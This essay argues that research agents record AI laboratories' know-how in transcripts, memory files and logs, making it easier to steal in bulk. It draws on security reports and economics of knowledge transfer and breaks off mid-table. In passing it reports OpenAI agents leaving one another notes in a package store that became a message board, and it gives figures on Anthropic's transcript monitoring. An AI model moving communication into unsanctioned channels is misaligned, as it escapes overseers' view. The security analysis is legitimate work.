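# How automated AI research turns researchers' know-how into records that can be stolen

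## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Companies that train AI models depend on know-how as well as chips and data. Researchers have carried much of that know-how in their heads, including which settings keep a training run stable and which promising ideas failed. A research agent is an AI model with tools and a goal that plans, writes code, runs experiments and reports over many steps. Most of what it does ends up in files, which a thief can copy far more easily than he can get know-how from a team of researchers.

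Suppose a training run goes wrong one night. The training program feeds a model huge amounts of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the text better. The "loss" measures how badly the model predicts, and it should fall steadily, but tonight it jumps. An engineer who has watched dozens of runs looks at the shape of the curve, suspects a corrupted batch of data, goes back to an earlier saved version of the model and skips the batch. She types "restarted, bad data" into the team's chat. If someone asked how she knew, she might say that it looked like a data problem.

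A research agent with the same job reads the log, lists possible causes and tries them one at a time. The jump remains with a smaller step size and with different chips, but disappears without the suspect batch. The agent then writes a fix and a short summary, and the company has a file containing the answer, the two wrong guesses and the evidence against each. If the engineer resigns, the company loses her skill at reading curves, but the agent's file stays on the server, where anyone who can open the folder can copy it.

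That file is a transcript, the record of one agent's run (papers also use the word trajectory). *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) defines it as a sequence of steps, each including who acted, what they did, what they observed, and the contents of the acting agent's private memory. Transcripts, code, settings, experiment logs, notes and summaries make up the research records. Some designers deliberately keep failures in these records. *XScientist* (2026), a protocol for research agents that run for a long time, stores a graph of every recorded experiment, including bugs, repairs and abandoned branches, so that a later agent can check whether someone changed the measure of success midway or dropped a failed comparison without reporting it.

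### Tacit and codified knowledge

The engineer's eye for curves is tacit knowledge: know-how that a person can use but has not written down, and often could not fully write down. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Codified knowledge is know-how in a form that people can store and copy, such as text, code or drawings. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026), a paper on how AI agents might inherit knowledge from one another, calls knowledge explicit when it is in a readable medium separate from the agent that produced it. Because the knowledge is separate from the agent, both a successor and a thief can use it.

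Tacit knowledge includes know-how that nobody has bothered to write down as well as know-how that nobody could, and AI researchers use Polanyi's word "tacit" for both. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) apply it to the tricks, implementation decisions and configuration choices that never reach any document. They also measured how much 23 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, left out. Experts had listed 8,921 things a person must get right to reproduce the papers' results, and the team checked each item against the paper's text. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the items, and only 37.3% of those that concerned writing code. Missing hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training starts, such as the step size) made up 26.2% of the gaps.

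Anyone who knows a hyperparameter can write it down, so at least a quarter of the gaps in those papers come from knowledge that could have been written down but wasn't. An agent has to write hyperparameters down, because it can only start a run by putting them into a command or a settings file. The case that agents turn this part of tacit knowledge into codified knowledge therefore looks strong.

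The argument is weaker for know-how that is hard to put into words. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an article based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes tacit knowledge as a craft that scientists build up over years and struggle to explain, such as the knack of getting cells to grow or a simulation to work properly. Users can now put some of this craft into agent "skills", which are often plain text files with instructions for a task, and the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva has distilled parts of her own research process into them. But the article claims only that skills make *some* know-how portable. *Hivemind* (2026), which describes a system for sharing agents' memories between colleagues, likewise claims only that the memories capture "residues" of tacit knowledge, the traces that surface while someone works with an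 AI system, and not everything Polanyi meant by the term.

In laboratory biology, capturing researchers' know-how takes deliberate work. The New York Times (2026) reported on Moshe Pritsker, a biologist who founded a journal in 2006 to publish videos of experiments, and on Transfyr, a company that is building a system to record laboratory work through video, audio and sensor logs. An AI researcher who works through a coding agent, by contrast, leaves a record without trying. Liu and colleagues call the research process in this setting "born digital and born textual". They overstate it a little when they write that every design choice already exists as text, because a researcher who tells an agent to drop one experiment and try another leaves a record of the instruction but may never type the reason.

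### Algorithmic insights

Most of what a laboratory knows is not worth stealing. The part that is worth stealing has a name in the security literature, and the most careful account of it comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and pieces of design know-how that make AI systems markedly better in some useful way, such as how well they perform, how efficiently they run or how easily a company can deploy them. They sort them by the stage at which they apply:

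- **Pretraining and training-time insights** improve a model before and during its main training. Examples are the transformer (the design behind today's language models), new training algorithms, methods of cleaning data at scale, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training.
- **Post-training insights** improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training.
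- **Inference and deployment insights** make a finished model cheaper, faster or better in use. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, belongs here, as do the programs wrapped around a model that let it use tools.

The definition covers the idea and its implementation. It excludes finished models, raw datasets, and public machine-learning knowledge, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into its own implementation.

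Such insights save a great deal of computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold gain each year from the same chips.

They also list the properties that determine how exposed an insight is and how much a thief would want it.

| Property | What it means | What it affects |
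| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity and size | Whether a few sentences convey the insight or it takes tens of thousands of lines of code | Security: one person can memorise a small insight |
| Access | How many people need it to do their jobs | Security: more people means more ways to reach it |
| Medium and location | Whether it sits in code, documents, slides, weights or someone's mind | Security: this decides which attacks can work |
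| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from how the product behaves | Security: a visible insight needs no theft |
| Transferability | How easily it carries over to other models, hardware or tasks | Value to a thief |
| Shelf life | How long it stays ahead of what others discover for themselves | Value to a thief |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism, for example, is central to the transformer but compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

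Automated research mostly changes the form in which know-how is stored. A training recipe can already exist as code, as internal documents and in its developers' memories, and each form can be stolen in a different way. Agents add transcripts of how the recipe was developed. This change also weakens the protection that size used to give. Nobody can memorize thirty thousand lines of code, but at forty characters a line they take up about 1.2 megabytes, less than many photographs. Size protects a complicated insight from a thief who relies on memory and conversation, but hardly at all from one who has reached the files.

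### Stealing an insight and stealing a model

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that, with the code to run them, make up a working model. An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), treated them as a developer's most valuable asset. A thief who steals the weights can run the model the same day, but one who steals an insight gains what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", because he can apply it to every model he trains from then on. Their example is RLHF. Someone who had stolen it before it was published would not have gained a model, but he could have made each of his own language models much more usable.

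To get that benefit he needs chips, data and engineers of his own. A thief without them can still sell the insight to someone better equipped, or use it to close one particular gap. So the same stolen document may be nearly worthless to one buyer and worth years of work to another, whereas weights are useful to almost anyone who can run them. (The line between the two is not perfectly clean, since weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.)

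Weights are also easier to contain than insights. They are large files in known places, and a company can require that they stay on its servers. Insights turn up on laptops, in chat and in meetings. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) imagines ranking a company's sensitive information from the past month by usefulness and keeping the top ten kilobytes. He counts the theft of one kilobyte of that, about 170 words of English, as a serious breach. Stealing the weights would mean moving about two terabytes. Dean says this is roughly a million times more data, but by his own figures it is two billion times more.

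Dean's kilobyte is what remains after someone who understands the work has picked out the best part. An insider can do this for a spy, which is one reason insiders are so useful. Stolen research records come unsorted, and a month of transcripts will contain far more routine debugging than secrets. Like weights, the records are files on a server, but their value to a thief is in the insights they contain.

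Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that insights needed protection years before model weights did. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not help China much, while stealing the recipes for the next kind of system could be worth a tenfold or greater increase in computing power. He worried about the theft of weights mainly once AI could automate AI research, because a country that stole the weights of an automated researcher could immediately automate its own research. He did not discuss the theft of an automated researcher's records without its weights.

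### The five claims

The argument that automated research makes know-how easier to steal in bulk, and harder to protect, comes apart into five claims:

1. Research agents now do much of the research.
2. The records they leave hold the know-how, including things that staff would not have written down.
3. An outsider who gets hold of the records can use them.
4. A thief can take the records in bulk, covering many projects at once.
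5. A laboratory will find its records harder to protect than its people's expertise.

The full conclusion depends on all five ideas. If the records omit the reasons behind decisions, a thief gets only settings that suit the laboratory's own machines. If outsiders can't understand the records, the thief gains little. And if a laboratory can secure its records more tightly than it can watch its staff, automation might leave it safer than before.

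Few sources make the whole argument, and those who argue parts of it have different aims. The evidence that agents do much of the research comes from people who build and use them. Latysheva expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight, though she adds that agents "aren't fully reliable yet", and Google DeepMind finds that testing ideas has sped up much less than producing them. Liu and colleagues make the fullest case that the records hold the know-how. They write as advocates of open science, so they want the thoroughness that would worry a security officer. They would call a research package sufficient only if a capable coding agent could reproduce the main result from it with no human help or outside information, which means a thief's agent could do the same.

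*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that long agent logs may be illegible to human experts in the field, which would make stolen logs harder to use. This matters much less if the thief has a model to read them.

Security writers come close to the argument only on peripheral points. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention chat logs, abandoned code and experimental branches as poorly guarded copies of insights. They note that staff without clearance might see restricted work through internal AI tools that have wide access to a company's code. They come closest to discussing bulk theft when they point out that one stolen password may give access to several stores of insights. Their evidence is a little old for this purpose, because the workshop behind the report took place in May 2025 and their judgements describe laboratories in which people still did most of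 the work. Only one of the workshop's twenty participants had expertise in AI research.

These writers lean against the argument's claim that records are harder to protect than people. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about spies, recruiters and careless talk. Aschenbrenner complained that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that some of them gossiped at San Francisco parties. He proposed vetting and monitoring the few dozen who truly need the details of a given breakthrough. Dean goes further and argues that automation helps. He expected about 2,000 people at the leading American company to have access to its main secrets through 2026, then 200 and later around 100 during 2027, as agents took over the research and the company closed off its staff from one another.

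Those numbers come from a scenario, and the fall Dean describes depends on government help as well as on automation. His reasoning about people is still sound, because a person who no longer does the research no longer needs to know its secrets. But the agents still have to read earlier results to build on them, and the remaining staff have to read the agents' work to direct it. A company that reduces the number of people who know its secrets may therefore also be adding to the files that contain them.

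## What a research agent writes down, and what it leaves out

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on each Claude model it releases. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

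The test is a small version of real research, with a goal, a measure of success and a long series of attempts, so it is convenient to follow from start to finish. The entries in this table are invented examples of what each part of the record might hold.

| Part of the record | What an agent might write there | What a person might have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task instructions | The goal, the files the agent may change, and a warning that one type of chip rounds numbers differently | Told a colleague the goal and assumed she knew about the chips |
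| Chain of thought | Loading the data probably takes longer than the arithmetic, so time that first | Thought it |
| Tool calls | The exact command for every timing run, and everything the computer printed in reply | Glanced at the output and closed the window |
| Code changes | Every edit, including eleven that the agent later undid | Saved the version that worked |
| Settings files | The number format and batch size (how many examples go into each training step) for all forty runs | Saved the best settings and perhaps a few others |
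| Results | Forty timings, two of them marked as unreliable because the machine was busy | Kept the timings and forgotten about the busy machine |
| Abandoned attempts | Merging two steps gave a 30% gain but failed the checks, because rounding errors built up | Remembered that it "didn't work" |
| Memory file | Don't merge those two steps again | Learned it |
| Notes to other agents | Data loading is the slow part on these machines, and the fix is in the shared folder | Mentioned it at lunch |
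| Final summary | A ninefold speed-up, the three changes that mattered most, and one idea left untried | Written something similar but shorter |

Some of the records in these rows are not new. Software teams have stored their code changes for decades, and many machine-learning groups already log settings and results automatically. Agents also record the reasoning that connects the entries, and much that a person would have thrown away.

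Instructions grow longer because an agent usually begins a run knowing only what is in its files and its training, so its supervisor has to write down things that a colleague would already know. Better agents need less instruction, though. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a few lines of text. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. The instructions contained almost no know-how, but the rest of the transcript would have contained a great deal, including which settings did not cause the crash.

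Records of failed experiments are probably the most valuable thing that agents add to the record. Suppose a laboratory tests twenty ideas, each for a day on a large cluster, and one works. Stealing the finished recipe saves a thief the day spent on the successful test, and stealing the failures too saves up to nineteen more days, depending on how many of the same bad ideas he would have tried.

Anthropic has shown, more or less by accident, how well stored sessions preserve wrong turns. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had gone off on a detour. It showed various models only the work up to each moment and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model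 or the researcher had chosen better. It judged the model's choice better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

The test favors the models over people, since Anthropic chose moments when the person had done badly. But Anthropic could run it only because each session recorded the mistake, the context that led to it and the eventual fix. A researcher asked about the same mistake a month later might not remember making it.

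Transcripts also contain secrets from files the agent reads. When an agent opens a file to learn how the laboratory cleans its data, the file's text goes into the transcript along with the agent's own writing. A transcript about a routine bug may therefore contain part of a training recipe.

Memory files and notes between agents are much shorter. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the agent writes down what it will need later. It keeps its conclusions and leaves out most of the steps that led to them. A good memory file is already a rough version of Dean's ten most useful kilobytes for one project.

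Agents also write to each other, sometimes without being asked. In 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had been leaving one another notes in a store meant for software packages, and that the notes had grown into a shared message board. People exchange much of this kind of information aloud. One Anthropic employee described office life before agents as a "gift economy of small favors", such as helping someone get a script to run.

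At OpenAI, help with broken experiments is moving from colleagues to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance fell during the year at the office hours several teams held for researchers with such problems, and that one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support. Those questions were already written down, but the move away from office hours turns conversations that nobody recorded into text.

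### How much of the research agents do

Anthropic's simplest measure is the share of its code that Claude writes. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The measure covers only merged code, not the throwaway scripts that researchers write for a single experiment. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

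Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and none of the work it measured at AL5.

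By Anthropic's figures, more than 90% of the work was at a level where AI either collaborates or leads, which matters more for theft than the 26% that most coverage opened with. A collaborating agent leaves a transcript just as a leading one does, and its transcript is likely to contain more of the person's know-how, because the person keeps correcting the agent.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents. Work that nobody wrote about would be hard to count, so the index may overstate the share of research that involves agents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for measuring this, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

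On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total running time had been lower than people's total working time. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

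These numbers are good evidence that agents produce a lot of records, but weaker evidence of how much research they accomplish. Four agents running side by side for a day count as at least four days, however little they achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's "researchers" also include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Records of those interventions are among the most useful to a thief, because they show where the agent went wrong and what an expert told it to do instead.

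The newest outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI still contributes to research mainly as an assistant, rather than fully autonomously.

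In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The American think tank IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August 2026. METR's estimate may differ partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. This dispute matters less for theft, because agents could write up most of a laboratory's work without making the laboratory any faster, and a thief could still take the records.

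Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the material is commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up risks giving others a roadmap. If the second reason is sincere, Anthropic believes that even an outsider's account of how its research speeds up, which would be far less detailed than the research records, would help a rival.

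### How much text the agents produce

Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Anthropic has not said how much they write. For illustration, suppose that each one writes 50 tokens a second around the clock:

30,000 agents × 50 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 130 billion tokens a day

At four characters a token, that is about 520 billion characters, or roughly half a terabyte of plain text. In four days the agents would write about two terabytes, the size Dean assumes for a set of stolen model weights.

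The assumption of 50 tokens a second is probably too high, because agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. As a rough check, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 32 million a day. To reach 130 billion tokens a day, the agents would have to write about 4,000 tokens (some 2,700 words) per decision. At a more modest 500 tokens per decision, the total falls to about 16 billion tokens, or 65 gigabytes a day. Both totals leave out the files and program output that agents read, which also go into the transcripts and could easily exceed what the agents write. A fair guess is between tens of gigabytes and a terabyte a day.

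Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, according to Mint. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If both monitoring systems cover the same agents, the average transcript contains only two to five decisions. Most transcripts would then record small tasks, such as a file search or a quick check that a program still runs, and long investigations like the crash hunt would be a small minority.

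The insights can be tiny by comparison. The attention mechanism fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the text, and d is the width of the Q and K tables. The formula scores how relevant each token is to each other token, turns the scores into proportions and mixes the tokens' information in those proportions. The formula and the definitions of its symbols take up a few hundred characters. If a laboratory's agents found something equally short next month, it might appear in one of many millions of transcripts, thousands of which would be about failed installations.

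That bulk gives the laboratory a little protection against a thief who copies files at random, but much less against one who knows where to look. The summaries and memory files take up little of the space, and the agents wrote them so that someone could find the important results without reading everything else.

### What stays out of the record

Agents still write very little about which questions to pursue. OpenAI sorted the tokens its coding agents produce by Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Between January and August 2026, every category of work grew, notably technical help and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

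Anthropic's most ambitious experiment with research agents, published in April 2026, had the same gap. A group of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from the weak supervisor's performance alone to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that distance in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

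Records from a project like that would let a thief retrace the experiments, but they would not include Anthropic's reasons for spending $18,000 on this problem or the other problems it had turned down. He could still infer a good deal, because the instructions name the chosen problem and the later runs show which results Anthropic built on. Knowing those choices may be enough to follow Anthropic a few months behind, but a thief who wanted to overtake it would have to choose his own questions, and would want Anthropic's reasons for that.

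Supervisors' judgement similarly goes unrecorded. Anthropic says that, for now, people are better than AI at picking worthwhile problems, telling sound results from doubtful ones and knowing when to give up on an approach. A researcher who distrusts a result may type only "run it again with more data", without telling the agent what looked wrong, so the transcript doesn't record the reason for the request.

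This may change if models take over more of these decisions, as the 129 detours suggest they might, because models tend to write out their reasons before they act. Those may not be their real reasons, however. The laboratories may also have less unrecorded judgement left to protect than they assume. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". On such days the transcripts may be the fullest account of the project.

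The agent's own skill is missing from the record too. On the same kind of task, with the same checks, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up and Mythos Preview a 52-fold one. Mythos Preview's transcript would contain the changes it made, and probably an argument for each. But its ability to find such changes in code it has never seen is spread across its weights, and no instruction file or memory note explains it. This is tacit knowledge in a form that Polanyi did not have to consider, because it can be copied as a file even though nobody has written it down. A thief who takes only the records gets the faster code, but he needs a model about as good as Mythos Preview to speed up the next program as much.

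## Does writing knowledge down make it easier to copy?

Someone who stole Mythos Preview's transcripts would have its faster code and the reasons it gave for each change. Whether the thief could do much with them is a new version of an old question. Since the 1970s, economists have measured what it costs one firm to learn what another already knows, and sociologists have followed scientists who tried to build equipment from other people's articles. They studied factories, lasers and bombs rather than AI, but their work gives a fair idea of when a document can replace help from the person who wrote it.

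### Why people leave know-how unwritten

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) doubted that much knowledge is tacit by nature. On their account, people usually leave know-how unwritten because writing it down would take more effort than it is worth. An expert has to spend time on it and sometimes has to invent a vocabulary. The benefit depends on how many people will use the document, how long it will stay accurate and how soon the people who know the subject will leave. A stable team of five may therefore never write down know-how that a company with thirty branches would put in a manual.

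Cowan and colleagues also explained why experts can seem to rely on unspoken craft when they don't. A group may have learned from a shared text so long ago that nobody opens it any more. They called this a displaced codebook. For example, an outsider may not understand two engineers who agree to use "the usual warm-up", but the phrase refers to the standard practice of starting a training run with small steps and then enlarging them, which textbooks explain. A thief who can't follow a laboratory's shorthand may need only one more document, and he may already have stolen it.

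Research agents change both sides of this calculation. An agent works by writing, so recording what it learns takes almost no extra effort. The records are also more useful to the laboratory, because without them each new run would start with none of what earlier runs had learned. By Cowan and colleagues' reasoning, a laboratory that relies on agents should write down far more than one that relies on people, even if nobody sets out to do so.

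Their critics thought they had made know-how sound too much like a list of facts. *Why All This Fuss about Codified and Tacit Knowledge?* (Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall, 2002) argued that a written version of a skill usually falls short of the skill itself. Nightingale (2003), in a reply about the economists Nelson and Winter, made Polanyi's point that a reader needs unwritten understanding to make sense of any text. Writing more down therefore doesn't mean that people need less tacit knowledge.

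Cowan and colleagues and Nightingale can both be right about a stolen training recipe. Agents record the step sizes and other settings that published papers leave out, as Cowan and colleagues would expect. But the reader must still know enough to understand what a step size is for, which is Nightingale's objection. A thief could employ engineers who can interpret the recipe or use a model that can. Experiments in which agents try to reproduce published research test how well models can do this.

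### The firm's dilemma

A company that opens a factory abroad wants its methods written down in a form that new staff can learn quickly. But Zander and Kogut (1995), who studied how companies move know-how between countries, pointed out in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities* that a skill that is easy to communicate inside the firm is also likely to be easier for competitors to imitate.

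Kogut and Zander tested this on Swedish manufacturers. *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* (Kogut and Zander, 2003), a companion article reprinted ten years after it first appeared, describes their questionnaire. From a list of 100 major Swedish innovations, they kept those from after 1960 and telephoned the companies to find engineers who knew each product's history. This gave them 44 innovations from 20 firms. Engineers completed the questionnaire for 35 of these, which the firms had moved to foreign manufacturing sites 82 times in total.

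The engineers' answers went into several scales. Codifiability measured how fully documents such as blueprints and manuals captured the manufacturing know-how. Teachability measured how easily new workers could learn it. Complexity measured how much manufacturing depended on several different kinds of process.

As the theory predicted, firms moved a technology abroad faster when its know-how was easier to codify and teach.

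Zander and Kogut found that the time competitors took to copy a product depended on how widely competitors already knew the manufacturing process and how continually the innovator improved the product or the way of making it. Good documentation helped the company's own factories, but Zander and Kogut did not find that it helped rivals copy the product faster.

This finding should not reassure a laboratory much. The study covered only thirty-five innovations, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. More importantly, the engineers rated how well documents captured the know-how, not whether competitors had read them, and good documents don't help a competitor who has never seen them. A thief has the documents, so in this respect he is more like the foreign factory, where good documentation did save time. But companies often send engineers and workers to teach the staff at a new site,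 and a thief would not get that help.

The companion article covers an intermediate case, in which outsiders receive the know-how with the owner's consent. Of the 82 transfers, 41 went to wholly owned subsidiaries. The other 41 went to licensees (26), joint ventures (12) and partners under other contracts (3). Kogut and Zander found that firms tended to keep complex technologies within their own subsidiaries and to transfer well-documented, easily taught ones to outsiders. By their coefficients, a technology one standard deviation more codifiable than another had about half the odds of being kept in-house.

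The firms evidently believed outsiders could use well-documented know-how. But Kogut and Zander could not collect detailed data on the recipients, so they could not rule out that some licensees may have succeeded because they were already skilled. A licensee can also call the innovator for help when a machine jams.

How easily a record can be copied also depends on whom it was written for. Kogut and Zander cite earlier research which found that firms with experience of transferring technology to outsiders went on to do so more often, and that experience of internal transfers led to more internal transfers. They suggest that a firm codifies know-how for its own use in ways peculiar to itself, while documents written for licensees make the next licence easier. Agents' records resemble both kinds of document. An agent writes for a successor that will remember nothing about the project, so it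 spells out more than a colleague would need. But it also refers to internal tools and folders that a thief may not have.

Kogut and Zander also observe that new technologies tend to be the least codified, and that uncodified technologies are hard to imitate quickly. A company's newest and most valuable know-how therefore used to have some protection because nobody had written it down yet. Agents remove most of that protection because they record a discovery while they are making it.

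### What copying costs

Transferring technology can be expensive even when its owner is willing to share it. Kogut and Zander report that Teece (1977) estimated the cost of transfer in a set of projects at between 2% and 59% of each project's total cost. Most of the expense came from codifying complex knowledge and teaching it to the recipients. The cost fell with each further transfer of the same technology and was lower when the recipient had more experience.

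In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied firms that copied competitors' products, using 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, the imitator spent about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% as long. In about half the cases, though, the imitator spent either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had. In about one case in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating had, which they attributed to the innovator's specialised know-how that its patents did not disclose.

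Internal records would probably have helped imitators most in those cases where copying was expensive. If it was expensive because the innovator kept its methods secret, a thief with the innovator's working notes would already have some of what other imitators had to work out for themselves.

AI laboratories have a similar hidden cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks, although the company reported using far less computing and money to train them. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, which excluded earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which researchers remove or change one part of a system to see how much it matters. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, though the two figures are not directly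 comparable because the same hardware served many purposes. A thief with another laboratory's logs could skip the experiments that DeepSeek left out of its figure.

Someone who steals research logs can skip the work they record only if he understands them. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used that term for the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what an organisation already knows, so a company does its own research partly to make discoveries and partly to be able to follow other people's. They found support for this in the research spending of American manufacturers, which varied with how hard the relevant outside knowledge was to learn. They also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice what it has missed.

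The greatest gains from a theft probably go to a competent laboratory that is a year or two behind its victim and has enough chips to act on what it reads. A more skilled laboratory has greater absorptive capacity, so it can use more of each transcript, but if it is nearly level with its victim, it already knows most of the contents. A weak laboratory would find far more that was new but would understand less of it.

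### Recipes with many interacting parts

Some things are hard to copy even when nothing about them is secret. In *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, Rivkin (2000) built a mathematical model to explain why. Its two main variables are the number of elements in a firm's strategy and how much each element's effect depends on the others. Rivkin deliberately left out the usual explanations, such as a leader owning resources its rivals can't get.

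When the elements of a strategy interact a lot, finding the best combination is an NP-complete problem, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. A firm that instead changes one element at a time and keeps whatever helps tends to get stuck at a mediocre combination. Changing any one element then makes matters worse, even though some quite different combination would be much better. Copying a successful rival's whole strategy is also hard, because small mistakes cause large losses.

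The settings in a training recipe depend on one another. The best step size depends on the batch size, the batch size depends on how much memory the chips have, and both affect how long the run should last. Suppose a recipe has 40 such settings and an imitator, working from gossip and published papers, has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all 40 right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With a 99% chance for each setting, the chance of getting all 40 right rises to 67%.

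A stolen settings file has no such errors. But if the thief's chips differ from the laboratory's, he has to change some of the settings, and each change may spoil others that he copied correctly. He can't learn how to do this from the finished code. Transcripts may help because they record failures that Rivkin's copycats would have to discover for themselves. For example, an agent that tried eight batch sizes will have recorded what happened to the step size each time.

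*Reproducing Knowledge*, a later simulation study, compares a firm that repeats its own success in a new place with a rival that tries to copy it. Both can easily reproduce simple strategies but not very intricate ones. At moderate complexity, the firm can succeed where the rival fails, provided that the firm has better information about the original success. A laboratory might hope for the same protection from a recipe that its own staff can reuse but competitors find too complicated to copy. But stolen research records narrow that difference in information, so complexity should protect a laboratory much better from a competitor who studies its products than from one who has its files.

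### When documents were not enough

The best-known evidence that people can fail to copy a technology from a written design comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that Canadian researchers had announced a few years earlier. Although the design was public, Collins found that no laboratory had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Talking to someone who only knew a lot about the subject was not enough.

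The early builders of the laser did not know that the length of one electrical lead mattered, so they couldn't have put it in an article. People who copied the layout of a working laser got the length right without knowing that they had.

In a later paper on measurements of sapphire crystals, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins distinguished five kinds of knowledge that fail to pass between laboratories. These categories can help check what a thief would still lack. The AI training examples in this table are invented.

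| Kind of knowledge | Example in AI training | Would an agent's records contain it? |
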